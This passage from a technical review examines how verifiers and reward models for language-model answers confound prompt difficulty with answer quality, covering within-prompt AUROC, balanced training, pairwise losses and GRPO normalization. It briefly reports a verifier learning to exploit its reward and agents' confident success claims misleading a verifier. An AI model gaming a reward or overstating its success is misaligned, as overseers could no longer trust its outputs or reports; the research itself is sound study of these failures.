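| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

The agent solved 34.4 percent of the issues in one attempt and 64.4 percent in at least one of 26 attempts. If choosing an attempt at random would also solve about 34.4 percent, removing the trajectory cut the recovery rate from 28 to 11 percent. The verifier chooses among attempts at the same issue, so lost information about difficulty can't explain the drop. The trajectory must have helped the verifier tell good attempts from bad ones.

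An agent's commentary can be evidence about a particular attempt because the agent often writes it after running code. For example, an agent may write that its fix works after it reproduces the bug, edits the code and sees the error disappear. But agents probably also write such sentences more often on easy issues, and they may express doubt or keep searching on hard ones. Across a whole test set, a verifier could therefore use the same sentence to recognise either an easy issue or a good patch.

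The table weakly suggests that the thoughts carry information about both issue difficulty and solution quality. Removing them lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, most of the loss from removing the whole trajectory, but lowered best-of-26 by only 1.4 points. That would fit if the thoughts were more useful for recognising easy issues than for choosing among attempts. However, 1.4 points is only seven issues, so the difference could easily be chance.

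An agent's commentary can also be wrong. Jain and colleagues found that when the verifier approved one failed attempt, its attention was highest on passages where the agent announced success and listed what it had done. Attention is only a rough guide to what determines a model's output, but the example shows how an agent's confident claims could mislead a verifier.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, hid the trajectory from every scorer for this reason. One language model explores the project and writes a checklist for the issue, and a prompted judge then marks each patch against it. With 16 attempts by Qwen3-32B, choosing a patch at random solved 22.6 percent of the issues, choosing by checklist solved 40.6 percent, and a perfect choice would have solved 51.4 percent, for a recovery rate of 62 percent. A good scorer can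 therefore get a lot of information from the patch alone. This result is compatible with the one in *R2E-Gym* because the judge here was GPT-5, a much stronger model than *R2E-Gym*'s 14-billion-parameter verifier.

Trajectory length is another ambiguous cue. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied a pipeline in which a trained verifier discards half of 16 attempts before the tests run. Replacing the verifier with a rule that kept the attempts with the fewest steps raised the final success rate from 46.6 to 47.6 percent for one agent and lowered it from 59.3 to 58.4 percent for another. The rule compares only attempts at the same issue, so brevity in this pipeline was a sign of quality and not just of an easy issue. However, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 9,374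 trajectories in which failed runs were longer than successful ones by the same agent, but often shorter than successful ones when different agents attempted the same task.

### Where the within-issue figure is known

None of the three studies of trained agent verifiers reports a within-issue AUROC. *SWE-RM* and *R2E-Gym* report best-of-N results, which show that their verifiers judge attempts better than chance but don't show how well the verifiers rank attempts below the top one. *SWE-Critix* reports only classification results pooled over issues, which don't show how well its verifier compares attempts at the same issue.

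*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) adapted the checklist method and tested it on 7,291 patches. On the 400 issues with both successful and failed patches, the prompted judge reached a high average within-issue AUROC of 0.826.

However, the patches came from fifteen different systems, while best-of-N usually chooses among attempts by one. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) points out that the successful attempt on any one issue usually comes from the stronger system, so a scorer that recognises the work of strong systems will rank most pairs correctly without judging the attempt. The paper separately tests the "upsets", in which the weaker system succeeded and the stronger one failed, because a scorer that only follows ability gets those wrong.

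Another result from Gerek and colleagues suggests that a system's ability does affect the scores its patches receive. When they ranked the systems by the average score of their failed patches alone, the order almost matched the ranking by success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.968. Failed patches from stronger systems may be closer to correct, and the checklist is meant to measure such partial success. But the 0.826 could still overstate how well the method would choose among repeated attempts by one agent.

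*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found a similar effect of ability in three prompted judges, which accepted failed patches more often when the patches came from stronger agents, even on the same issue. The judges' rate of accepting failed patches fell by 38 to 48 percentage points as the share of other agents that solved an issue rose from none to all, whereas a difficulty-only scorer would accept more patches on easier issues.

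The clearest evidence from agents' repeated attempts at the same task concerns monitors, which predict during a run whether it will fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared runs by the same agent on the same task, so the runs did not differ in agent ability or task difficulty. Published monitors often have pooled AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94, but a score based only on each task's failure rate reached up to 0.945. Among attempts by one agent at one task, the monitors' AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run, although it improved later. The researchers estimate that this AUROC must reach about 0.84 to 0.93 before stopping runs early saves enough computation to be worthwhile.

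## Changing the training data and the loss

Pooled training teaches a verifier to recognise difficulty because the prompt helps predict the label. A developer can remove that incentive by choosing training answers so that the prompt no longer predicts the label, or by using a loss that only compares answers to the same prompt. Developers of mathematics reward models often combine the two. The arithmetic behind both is sound, but there is much less direct evidence that they make a verifier better at judging between answers to the same prompt.

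### Balancing each prompt

The simplest remedy is to drop every prompt whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, and to take equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers from each remaining prompt. If 90 of 100 answers to an easy prompt are correct, the developer keeps the 10 incorrect answers and a random 10 of the correct ones.

Random selection changes how many correct answers the training set contains, but not what correct or incorrect answers look like. The likelihood ratio therefore stays the same, while the prompt's pass rate becomes one half. By Bayes' rule, the ideal score on the balanced data is

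$$\log\frac{0.5}{0.5} + \log\frac{P(r\mid x,Y=1)}{P(r\mid x,Y=0)} = \log\frac{P(Y=1\mid x,r)}{P(Y=0\mid x,r)} - \log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)},$$

where the probabilities on the right are the ones before balancing. The new score is the original log-odds minus the log-odds of the pass rate.

In the earlier example, an ideal verifier gave 0.75 to a weak-looking answer to an easy prompt (pass rate 0.9), despite evidence of 3 to 1 against it, and 0.25 to a strong-looking answer to a hard prompt (pass rate 0.1), despite evidence of 3 to 1 in its favour. After balancing, the score depends only on the evidence, so the weak-looking answer gets 0.25 and the strong-looking one gets 0.75.

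Balancing also removes the pressure to learn difficulty early in training. While the verifier still predicts 0.5 for everything, the gradients from the 10 correct and 10 incorrect answers cancel for any weight on a prompt-only feature. Memorising pass rates doesn't help either, because every prompt in the training set now has the same pass rate.

Balancing the data also stops difficulty cues inside the answer from predicting correctness, which hiding the prompt would not do. If answers are long only because the problem is hard, length is equally common among the right and wrong answers to that problem, so in balanced data it doesn't help the verifier tell them apart. The verifier can still use any cue that separates right from wrong answers to the same prompt, even one that has little to do with the reasoning. For example, it could still learn that answers cut off by a length limit are usually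 wrong.

Balancing can lower a verifier's pooled AUROC without making it worse at ranking answers to the same prompt. Suppose 75 percent of correct answers to every prompt have some visible feature, and 25 percent of incorrect ones do. If there are many prompts, half with a pass rate of 0.9 and half with 0.1, the ideal score has a pooled AUROC of about 0.945 before balancing and 0.75 after. The within-prompt AUROC is 0.75 in both cases, because subtracting the same constant from the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change their order. A developer comparing the two verifiers by pooled AUROC would reject the balanced one, although they are equally good at best-of-N.

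The example also shows that balancing would not improve a perfect learner's best-of-N results. It may still help real verifiers, which learn imperfectly, because a verifier that can't lower its loss by recognising difficulty would plausibly learn more about the answers. Only an experiment can show how large this effect is.

### Balancing the whole dataset

Many developers balance correct and incorrect answers only across the whole pool. If a share $\pi$ of all the answers is correct, this subtracts the same constant, $\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, from every ideal score, so the gap between easy and hard prompts does not change. In the running example, exactly half of all the answers are already correct, and the prompt still explains 64 percent of the variance.

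*Critique to Verify* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a verifier that writes a critique and then a verdict. On imbalanced data, the verifier learned to exploit the reward, presumably by favouring the more common verdict. Sampling equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions overall stopped this. But even with equal totals, as in the running example, a verifier that approves every answer to an easy prompt and rejects every answer to a hard one would be right 90 percent of the time.

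Hu and Chong balanced the larger part of the SWE-Critix training data this way. They kept all the failed attempts and added successful ones, taking issues in rotation, until there were equal numbers of each. The rotation spreads the successes over many issues, but an issue that the agent never solved still has only failed attempts, so recognising the issue still helps the verifier predict the label.

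Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, describe their training data as a balanced mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, which could mean either kind of balancing. They compared verifiers that output only a score with verifiers that first reason in writing, both trained on GSM8K. One test problem involves two streaming services that cost $10 each, and the proposed solution counts only one of them. The score-only verifier gave this solution 0.999, and the reasoning verifier gave it 0.0015. Balanced data had not taught the score-only verifier to detect the missing charge. On competition problems, the reasoning verifier also matched the score-only verifier's best-of-32 accuracy with 6.4 times fewer solutions.

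### Six answers per problem

Two well-documented mathematics reward models were trained on answers selected within each problem, using a loss that compares those answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, used 361,000 English and 257,000 Chinese problems, each with six answers marked right or wrong by their final result. They removed problems whose answers were all right or all wrong. Because this could leave mostly simple problems, they added answers from earlier versions of the model and from models of other sizes, which gave a better spread of difficulty and an even ratio of correct to incorrect answers.

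*AceMath* (2024) describes a similar method, used on 356,000 problems. For most of them, 14 language models each wrote four answers, and the developers sampled six of these per problem, balancing correct and incorrect ones and dropping problems whose answers all had the same label.

Using several models keeps more problems in the training set, but it introduces another shortcut. Suppose a strong model solves a problem in six of ten attempts and a weak model in one of ten. Six of the seven correct answers then come from the strong model, but only four of the 13 incorrect ones do. A verifier that only recognised the strong model's writing would have a within-prompt AUROC of 0.77 on these answers, and drawing equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones wouldn't change that. Such a verifier would be useless for choosing among answers from one model. The developer could remove this shortcut by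 balancing each combination of prompt and model, but would lose more groups.

In *AceMath*, when a single 7-billion-parameter model wrote all the candidates and the larger, 72-billion-parameter reward model chose among them, accuracy rose from 72.6 percent with 8 candidates to 74.4 percent with 128. This is somewhat reassuring, because recognising which model wrote an answer couldn't have produced that improvement.

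### Comparing answers inside a group

A loss that compares answers to the same prompt removes the effect of the prompt's pass rate, even if the numbers of correct and incorrect answers are unequal. Statisticians call this method *conditional logistic regression* and use it in matched case-control studies, which compare each patient with healthy people of, say, the same age and neighbourhood.

Suppose the log-odds that answer $i$ is correct are $\alpha_x + s_i$, where $\alpha_x$ is a constant for the prompt and $s_i$ depends on the answer. Take two answers, $a$ and $b$, sampled independently. The probability that only $a$ is correct is proportional to $e^{\alpha_x+s_a}$, and the probability that only $b$ is correct is proportional to $e^{\alpha_x+s_b}$, with the same factor in both cases. Given that exactly one is correct, the probability that it is $a$ is therefore

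$$\frac{e^{\alpha_x+s_a}}{e^{\alpha_x+s_a}+e^{\alpha_x+s_b}} = \sigma(s_a-s_b).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with correctness in place of human preference. The pass rate affects only $\alpha_x$, which cancels.

The same argument works for larger groups. If $k$ of $n$ answers are correct, the probability that they are the particular set $C$ is

$$P(C \mid k \text{ correct}) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{i\in C} s_i\right)}{\sum_{|S|=k}\exp\left(\sum_{i\in S} s_i\right)},$$

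where the sum in the denominator covers every possible set $S$ of $k$ answers. With three correct answers out of six, there are 20 such sets. In a unanimous group there is only one, so its probability is 1 whatever the scores, and the group teaches the verifier nothing. The conditional loss drops unanimous groups automatically.

A developer might instead fit a separate $\alpha_x$ for each training prompt. With one correct and one incorrect answer per prompt, the fitted constant centers the two predicted log-odds on zero, so each is only half the score gap away from zero. Training compensates by making the gap twice as large as it should be. The conditional loss avoids this because it does not estimate the constant.

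Both mathematics reward models use a simpler loss that averages over all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer:

$$-\frac{1}{k(6-k)}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{incorrect}}\log\sigma(s_i-s_j).$$

If each term were 1 when the correct answer scored higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise, the average would be the within-prompt AUROC for that problem. Averaging these values over problems would weight each problem equally. Training on this loss is therefore close to directly optimising within-prompt AUROC, the metric that matters for best-of-N.

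This "listwise" version also takes less compute. The model scores each of the six answers once and reuses the scores in every pair. Processing the nine pairs of an evenly split group separately would take 18 scores. In the *AceMath* experiments, training on separate pairs took 3.7 times as long.

The same experiments compared several losses. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter reward model picked a correct answer from eight candidates, averaged over seven benchmarks.

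| Change to the training recipe | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (listwise loss) | 67.41% |
| Separate pairs | 67.33% |
| Random choice of the six answers | 67.07% |
| Cross-entropy on each answer | 66.93% |
| Squared error on each answer | 66.79% |

The 72-billion-parameter reward model reached 69.53 percent with the listwise loss and 68.66 percent with cross-entropy. Comparing answers within a problem therefore improved results by about half a point to one point. Starting the smaller model from a different language model changed its result about as much as switching to cross-entropy did.

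The developers had already balanced the answers to each problem, which removes most of the information about difficulty under any loss, so these small gaps don't show that the choice of loss matters little in general. The ablation doesn't include the more useful experiment, which would compare cross-entropy on balanced groups with cross-entropy on the original, unbalanced ones and report within-prompt AUROC for both.

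The recipe seems to produce a reward model that can judge answers. AceMath-7B-RM reached a median within-prompt AUROC of 0.92 in Tao and colleagues' test, and *AceMath* confirms that the developers trained the model on the same kind of comparison that the test measures.

Training on pairs doesn't guarantee a better verifier, however. Zhang and colleagues also trained verifiers on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions using DPO, a method that derives the score from the probability the model gives to the solution. These verifiers did worse than ones trained to answer "Yes" or "No" about one solution at a time. DPO differs from an ordinary reward model in more than its use of pairs, so the result is weak evidence about pairwise losses in general.

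### Comparisons for verifiers that write first

Developers can apply the same idea to a verifier that writes a critique before giving a score. In Song and colleagues' method, the verifier writes several critiques of each of two answers. In one version, the reward for each critique of the preferred answer is the share of the rejected answer's scores that its own score beats. If the preferred answer's scores are 7 and 6 and the rejected answer's are 6 and 4, the critique that gave 7 earns 1 and the critique that gave 6 earns 0.5. The rewards depend only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so the verifier can't earn more by recognising an easy prompt.

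On average across three benchmarks, the resulting models did 2.8 percent better than earlier generative reward models that score one answer at a time. The earlier models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

Hu and Chong used GRPO in the second stage of training, but with a different reward. The verifier earns +1 if its verdict on an attempt agrees with the tests and −1 if it doesn't. GRPO compares eight verdicts on that one attempt and never compares two attempts at the same issue, so a verifier that approves attempts at easy issues and rejects attempts at hard ones still earns a high reward. Group normalization when training a verifier therefore doesn't necessarily remove difficulty from its scores.

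### A ranking loss with little to rank

Wang and colleagues trained a model to read GPT-2's latent reasoning. It predicted well which problems GPT-2 would solve but ranked continuations of the same problem poorly, so they added a ranking loss that trained it specifically to compare those continuations.

| | Without ranking loss | With ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC across problems | 0.827 | 0.833 |
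| Rank correlation among siblings | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| Better sibling chosen, large gaps | 59.6% | 61.4% |
| Value of chosen sibling minus value of default | −1.30 points | −0.95 points |

Every figure improved, but only slightly. The reader with the ranking loss did better in 15 of 18 search settings, equally well in one and worse in two. Its best accuracy was 41.1 percent, still below the 42.3 percent of the model's ordinary answers. All 18 settings used the same 300 problems, so they aren't independent tests.

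A ranking loss can only help if the input contains differences that the verifier can learn to detect. In just over half of the groups, all siblings had the same estimated value, so there was nothing to rank. In a plot of the latent states, siblings formed one tight cluster per problem, and the verifier did not capture how their values varied within each cluster. It also had no access to the problem text.

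### Subtracting the prompt's mean from the features

Probes allow a more direct remedy, because the researcher can edit their inputs. *Feature centring* averages the hidden states of all the answers to a prompt and subtracts that average from each one. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 11 for a correct answer to an easy problem and 10 for an incorrect one, but 2 for a correct answer to a hard problem and 1 for an incorrect one. A probe could use this number mainly to tell which problem is easy. After centring, the number is 0.5 for both correct answers and −0.5 for both incorrect ones.

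For a linear probe with weights $w$, centring changes the score of answer $i$ to

$$w\cdot(h_i-\bar h_x) = w\cdot h_i - w\cdot\bar h_x,$$

where $h_i$ is the answer's hidden state and $\bar h_x$ is the prompt's average. The last term is a prompt constant. Centring the inputs of a finished linear probe therefore can't improve its ranking within a prompt. Any improvement has to come from training on centred states, which can lead to different weights.

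Centring also leaves the spread of the states unchanged, so if answers to hard problems differ more from one another, a nonlinear classifier could still estimate difficulty from the size of the differences. Computing the average requires several answers to the same prompt, although a linear probe trained on centred states can later rank uncentred ones.

In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used centring to study models that write code, mostly diffusion models, which revise a whole program over several passes. Their probes used hidden states averaged over the whole program, and they kept all attempts at a problem on the same side of the train-test split. The within-problem AUROC was 0.842 for DiffuCoder, a diffusion model, and 0.677 for Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes one token at a time.

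These probes evidently measured more than difficulty. But the models' own confidence did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.838 for DiffuCoder and 0.703 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Both probe results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer using the same scores they reported. DiffuCoder's result comes from only 95 programs for 19 problems.

In a separate control, the researchers tested whether a probe was only recognising programming style. They made small edits to programs, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", and compared versions that passed the tests with versions that failed. The probe's AUROC for telling them apart was 0.670 on one benchmark and 0.692 on another. This comparison is demanding because the programs are almost identical.

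Centring did not fix the early-token probe that Bulut tested. After four tokens, a probe trained on centred states had a within-prompt AUROC of 0.490, compared with 0.515 for an uncentred probe trained on the same 22 problems, and both confidence intervals included chance. The best centred result was 0.556 after 32 tokens, with a confidence interval from 0.522 to 0.588. When Bulut shuffled the labels within each problem, the average AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.54, so 0.556 may reflect a real but weak signal.

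After four tokens, the shared, centred probe reached 0.93 and 0.86 on two of the three problems where a separate probe had worked well, but only 0.33 on the third, where it tended to rank the wrong answers higher. This suggests that a single probe has trouble even when there is a signal to find because a feature that indicates failure on one problem can indicate success on another.

### Explaining why one attempt worked and another failed

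Labels record which attempt succeeded but not why. In the first stage of SWE-Critix, Hu and Chong picked one successful and one failed attempt at the same issue and had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, compare them. The model summarised each attempt, classified the mistakes, and explained what led to success or failure. The researchers then rewrote these analyses so that each covered only one attempt, and fine-tuned the verifier on them.

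This data is balanced for every issue, so the issue doesn't predict the verdict. The comparison also directs the explanation towards the differences between the attempts. The issue's difficulty could explain a single failure, but not why another attempt at the same issue succeeded. However, the teacher may notice a mistake only because it has seen the successful attempt, which the verifier won't have when it is used.

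The table shows the results on new issues after each stage of training.

| | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85% | 0.3% | 57% |
| After training on the explanations | 67% | 62% | 66% |
| After reinforcement learning | 85% | 64% | 78% |

The first stage stopped the model from approving almost every attempt. Its accuracy after this stage is 66 percent, no better than approving every attempt, but the average of its accuracy on correct attempts and its accuracy on incorrect attempts is 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for a verifier that approves everything.

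The second stage raised that average to 75 percent, almost entirely by accepting more successes. Its data was balanced only in total and its reward scored each verdict separately, so the verifier could have improved by learning which issues are easy. The second stage also used about ten times as much data as the first, which may be the simpler explanation. Measuring within-issue AUROC after each stage would help decide between these explanations. Hu and Chong plan to train a verifier without the explanations, but until someone does, we won't know how much the contrast contributed.

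### The costs

All these remedies discard information that some developers need. The strong-looking answer to the hard prompt now scores 0.75, although it has only a one-in-four chance of being correct. That score is harmless in best-of-N but can mislead a developer who uses it to decide whether to show the answer to a user. The developer can recover the probability by estimating the pass rate separately and adding its log-odds to those of the score. If the answering model improves, the developer may then need to update only the pass-rate estimate.

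Balanced cross-entropy has an advantage over pairwise losses because its ideal score is 0.5 on every prompt when the evidence in an answer is neutral. A pairwise loss sets no such reference point, since adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves the loss unchanged.

Requiring both passing and failing answers to each prompt can eliminate most prompts. In Miglani and colleagues' DiffuCoder experiment, with five attempts per problem, only 19 of 120 problems had both passing and failing programs. With eight attempts per problem from Qwen2.5-Coder, 56 of 180 did. Hu and Chong's 10,390 paired attempts imply about 5,200 mixed issues, or roughly an eighth of the issues available for training. More attempts per prompt would help, but even with 256 answers to each problem, Bulut found enough variation in only 22 of 128. The remaining prompts are also unrepresentative because they are of middling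 difficulty for the model that wrote the answers.

Balancing also discards answers within the remaining groups, including 80 correct ones from the easy group of 100. A developer can keep them by giving each incorrect answer nine times the weight of a correct one, but training then depends heavily on the ten incorrect answers and on whether their labels are right.

Those labels are the least reliable ones. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects a share $\varepsilon$ of correct answers, perhaps because it doesn't recognise 0.5 as one half. Of the answers it labels incorrect, the share that are really correct is

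$$\frac{\varepsilon p}{\varepsilon p + 1 - p},$$

where $p$ is the true pass rate. With an error rate of 2 percent, this share is 2 percent at a pass rate of 0.5, 15 percent at 0.9 and 66 percent at 0.99. If the model always answers correctly, the group looks mixed only because of the checker's mistakes, and every comparison it supplies is false. Pairwise losses have the same weakness. In ordinary pooled training, by contrast, no more than 2 percent of the labels would be wrong in any of these groups.

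*AceMath* dealt with this by first scoring the candidates with another reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B. For each problem, it drew correct answers from the 14 highest-scoring candidates and incorrect answers from the 14 lowest-scoring ones. A correct answer that the checker had wrongly rejected would probably score too well to be drawn as an incorrect one. This selection raised best-of-8 accuracy from 67.07 to 67.41 percent. But it also removes convincing incorrect answers, which are the most useful for training a verifier, and it can pass on the other reward model's mistakes. Because the selected answers are not a random sample of the correct and incorrect ones, the log-odds formula for balanced data holds only approximately.

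## Normalizing scores within a group, and when difficulty information is useful

Most verifiers' scores depend partly on the prompt, however their developers trained them. Whether this matters depends on what the developer does with the scores. Write the score of answer $i$ to prompt $x$ as

$$r_i = C(x) + d_i,$$

where $C(x)$ is the prompt constant and $d_i$ is the part that differs between answers. Best-of-N picks the answer with the largest $d_i$, whatever $C(x)$ is. Subtracting the group mean also removes the constant exactly:

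$$r_i - \bar r = \big(C(x) + d_i\big) - \big(C(x) + \bar d\big) = d_i - \bar d.$$

A difficulty-only scorer, for which every $d_i$ is zero, therefore gives no training signal. GRPO's full formula would divide zero by zero, but *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantages to zero in this case. Adding the scorer's output to the reward from an exact checker also does no direct harm, because the advantages are the same as with the checker alone.

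The constant cancels exactly only if it is added to the score the developer uses. For a verifier that outputs probabilities, the base rate shifts the log-odds instead. Suppose one answer has evidence of 3 to 1 in its favour and another has 3 to 1 against it. On a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5, an ideal verifier gives them 0.75 and 0.25, a gap of 0.50. On a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9, it gives them 0.96 and 0.75, a gap of 0.21. The base rate therefore still affects the size of the advantages after the mean is subtracted. This is reasonable if the developer wants to maximise the expected number of correct answers. A developer who wants to avoid the effect can use log-odds as the reward.

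### Dividing by the standard deviation

Suppose a verifier gives four answers the scores 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.80. The mean is 0.80, and subtracting it leaves 0, 0.01, −0.01 and 0. The standard deviation is about 0.0071, so dividing by it gives advantages of

$$0,\quad 1.41,\quad -1.41,\quad 0.$$

Normalizing scores within a group subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so two correct and two incorrect answers with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the scores in a group differ by only 0.01, the same division enlarges that difference, which may be pure noise, until it affects training at least as strongly as a real difference between right and wrong.

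Dividing by the standard deviation has a fairly mild effect when rewards are right-or-wrong. In a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division multiplies the advantages by between 2 and 3. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured this factor in real GRPO runs and found that it averaged 2.84 on the hardest prompts and 2.43 on easy ones, counting only the groups that contributed to training. The spread of a learned verifier's scores has no such lower limit, so the factor can be much larger, as in the example above, where it is 141.

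*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as true quality $f_i$ plus noise with variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the scores in a group is then roughly $\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$. If the answers are about equally good, nearly all of that variance is noise, and dividing by the group's standard deviation scales the noise up to a standard deviation of 1. A verifier that mostly measures difficulty has the same problem even when the answers differ in quality, because its scores barely reflect those differences.

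Random noise tends to average out over many groups, but a small, consistent preference does not. Suppose a verifier measures only difficulty, except that it gives longer answers an extra 0.01. A group with two long and two short answers might score 0.81, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.80, which normalization turns into 1, 1, −1 and −1. The language model would then learn to write longer answers, just as it would if length made them correct.

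Fractional rewards can cause similar trouble even without a learned verifier. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains models to recommend lists of items, and the reward for a list is the share of people who named an item on it. If 40 people responded and one list matches a single person's choice while the others match none, the division used to normalize scores gives that list the same advantage as if it had matched all 40. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. Another, which also controlled output length, trained normally, so the paper treats the calculation as a worst case.

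### Dropping the division

The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this for a different reason, in a method called Dr. GRPO. It argues that dividing by each question's standard deviation gives very easy and very hard questions extra weight, which it calls a "question-level difficulty bias".

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the size of this effect for right-or-wrong rewards. If $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation, the update for a prompt is proportional to $\sigma$ with the division and to $\sigma^2$ without it. Evenly split prompts get the most weight either way, but in groups of eight, a prompt with one correct answer gets 66 percent as much with the division and 44 percent without it. On Big-Math, a collection of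 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, the division raises extreme prompts' share of the training signal from 13.9 to 24.7 percent.

That extra weight may be useful. In a simulated training run by Bay and Yearick, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled. According to *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), dividing also keeps advantages at a similar size across prompts, which makes training more stable.

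The original Dr. GRPO experiment doesn't settle the question for learned verifiers, because it used right-or-wrong rewards and Dr. GRPO also drops a second division, by the length of each answer. The main benefit was much shorter wrong answers, which the paper attributes largely to dropping the division by length.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* provides a more relevant test, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a preference reward model, with and without the division. Dropping the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7 to 52.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, and from 61.1 to 68.1 percent on creative writing. It made little difference in mathematics, where an exact checker supplied the rewards. One would expect this pattern if the division mainly amplifies noise in learned scores. However, with the paper's own method, which also rewards variety,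 dropping the division helped on AlpacaEval but slightly lowered the creative-writing score.

One compromise is to subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that a group with tiny differences keeps tiny advantages. In *Many Right Answers*, the fractional reward kept improving with this kind of scaling, although scaling by group worked better for one of the models. Another compromise is to add a constant to the denominator. Many implementations already add a very small one to avoid dividing by zero, but it would have to be much larger to help here. Adding 0.1 would shrink the advantages in the first example from ±1.41 to ±0.09, while a group split evenly between right and wrong answers would still get ±0.83.

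### Normalizing correct and incorrect answers separately

A developer who has an automatic checker can use it to limit the influence of the learned scores. Tao and colleagues split each group into the answers that the checker accepts and those it rejects, then rescale the reward model's scores within each part. If $r$ is an answer's score and the minimum and maximum cover only its own part of the group, the new reward is

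$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{r-\min r}{\max r-\min r+\epsilon} & \text{if the checker rejects the answer,}\\[2ex] 1-\beta + 2\beta\,\dfrac{r-\min r}{\max r-\min r+\epsilon} & \text{if it accepts the answer,}\end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On problems that are easy to check, the researchers set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.05. Rejected answers then get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. The prompt constant cancels in $r - \min r$, and no rejected answer can outscore an accepted one.

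The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base after training with each kind of reward. "Easy" and "hard" describe how easily a program can check the answers, not how difficult the problems are.

| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easy to check | Checker | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to check | Both, normalized separately | 62.0 | 66.3 |
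| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to check | Checker | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to check | Both, normalized separately | 56.8 | 56.5 |

The combination scored highest in every column, though sometimes by less than two points. A weighted average of the checker's verdict and the reward model's score did much worse. With three different weights, it scored 55.9 to 58.7 percent on the easy-to-check tests, about the same as the checker alone. How the two rewards are combined therefore matters, as well as the extra information. On a second, weaker model trained on easy-to-check problems, the combination beat the better of the two single rewards by about two points.

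Separate normalization doesn't remove the danger of dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the checker rejects all four answers in the first example. Rescaling turns their scores into 0, 0.05, −0.05 and 0, and dividing by the standard deviation turns these back into 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0. The narrow range limits the reward model's influence in mixed groups, but it limits it in unanimous groups only if the developer drops the division. The method is supposed to help most in unanimous groups, because the checker alone provides no signal there.

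Tao and colleagues also give more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. Adding this weighting raised accuracy on the easy-to-check tests from 60.8 to 62.0 percent. Their formula multiplies every reward in a group by the same number, so later dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel the weighting. The weighting can therefore help only if training omits that division or applies the weight after it.

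### Where the prompt constant remains

Some developers sample only one answer per prompt, so they have no group mean to subtract. If they subtract the batch's average reward instead, the prompt constant stays in the advantage. For example, if the difficulty-only scorer gives 0.9 to answers to easy prompts and 0.1 to answers to hard ones, a batch with equal numbers of each averages 0.5. Every answer to an easy prompt then gets an advantage of 0.4, even if it is wrong, and every answer to a hard prompt gets −0.4, even if it is right.

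Adding a constant to every score for the same prompt leaves the average update unchanged, as subtracting a baseline does, but makes individual updates noisier. The same noise arises even with an exact checker. For two prompts with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the average squared advantage is 0.25 with a batch-wide baseline and 0.09 with a separate baseline for each prompt. A value model can supply the separate baselines.

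Filtering data with one fixed cutoff causes a more lasting problem, because later training can't make up for answers the developer has thrown away. Take the earlier balancing example, with 1,000 answers to easy prompts and 1,000 to hard ones, where 75 percent of correct answers and 25 percent of incorrect ones have some feature. The table shows which answers pass a cutoff of 0.5 if the verifier outputs the true probability of correctness, and which pass if it scores only the evidence in the answer, as it would after balanced training.

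| Score | Easy, correct | Easy, wrong | Hard, correct | Hard, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence only | 675 | 25 | 75 | 225 |

Filtering by the true probability keeps only answers to easy prompts, so a model fine-tuned on them would mostly practise what it can already do. Removing the base rate brings back some hard prompts, but three-quarters of the answers kept for those prompts are wrong. Changing the cutoff can't fix this, so the developer needs a verifier that judges answers better, or an exact checker for the hard prompts.

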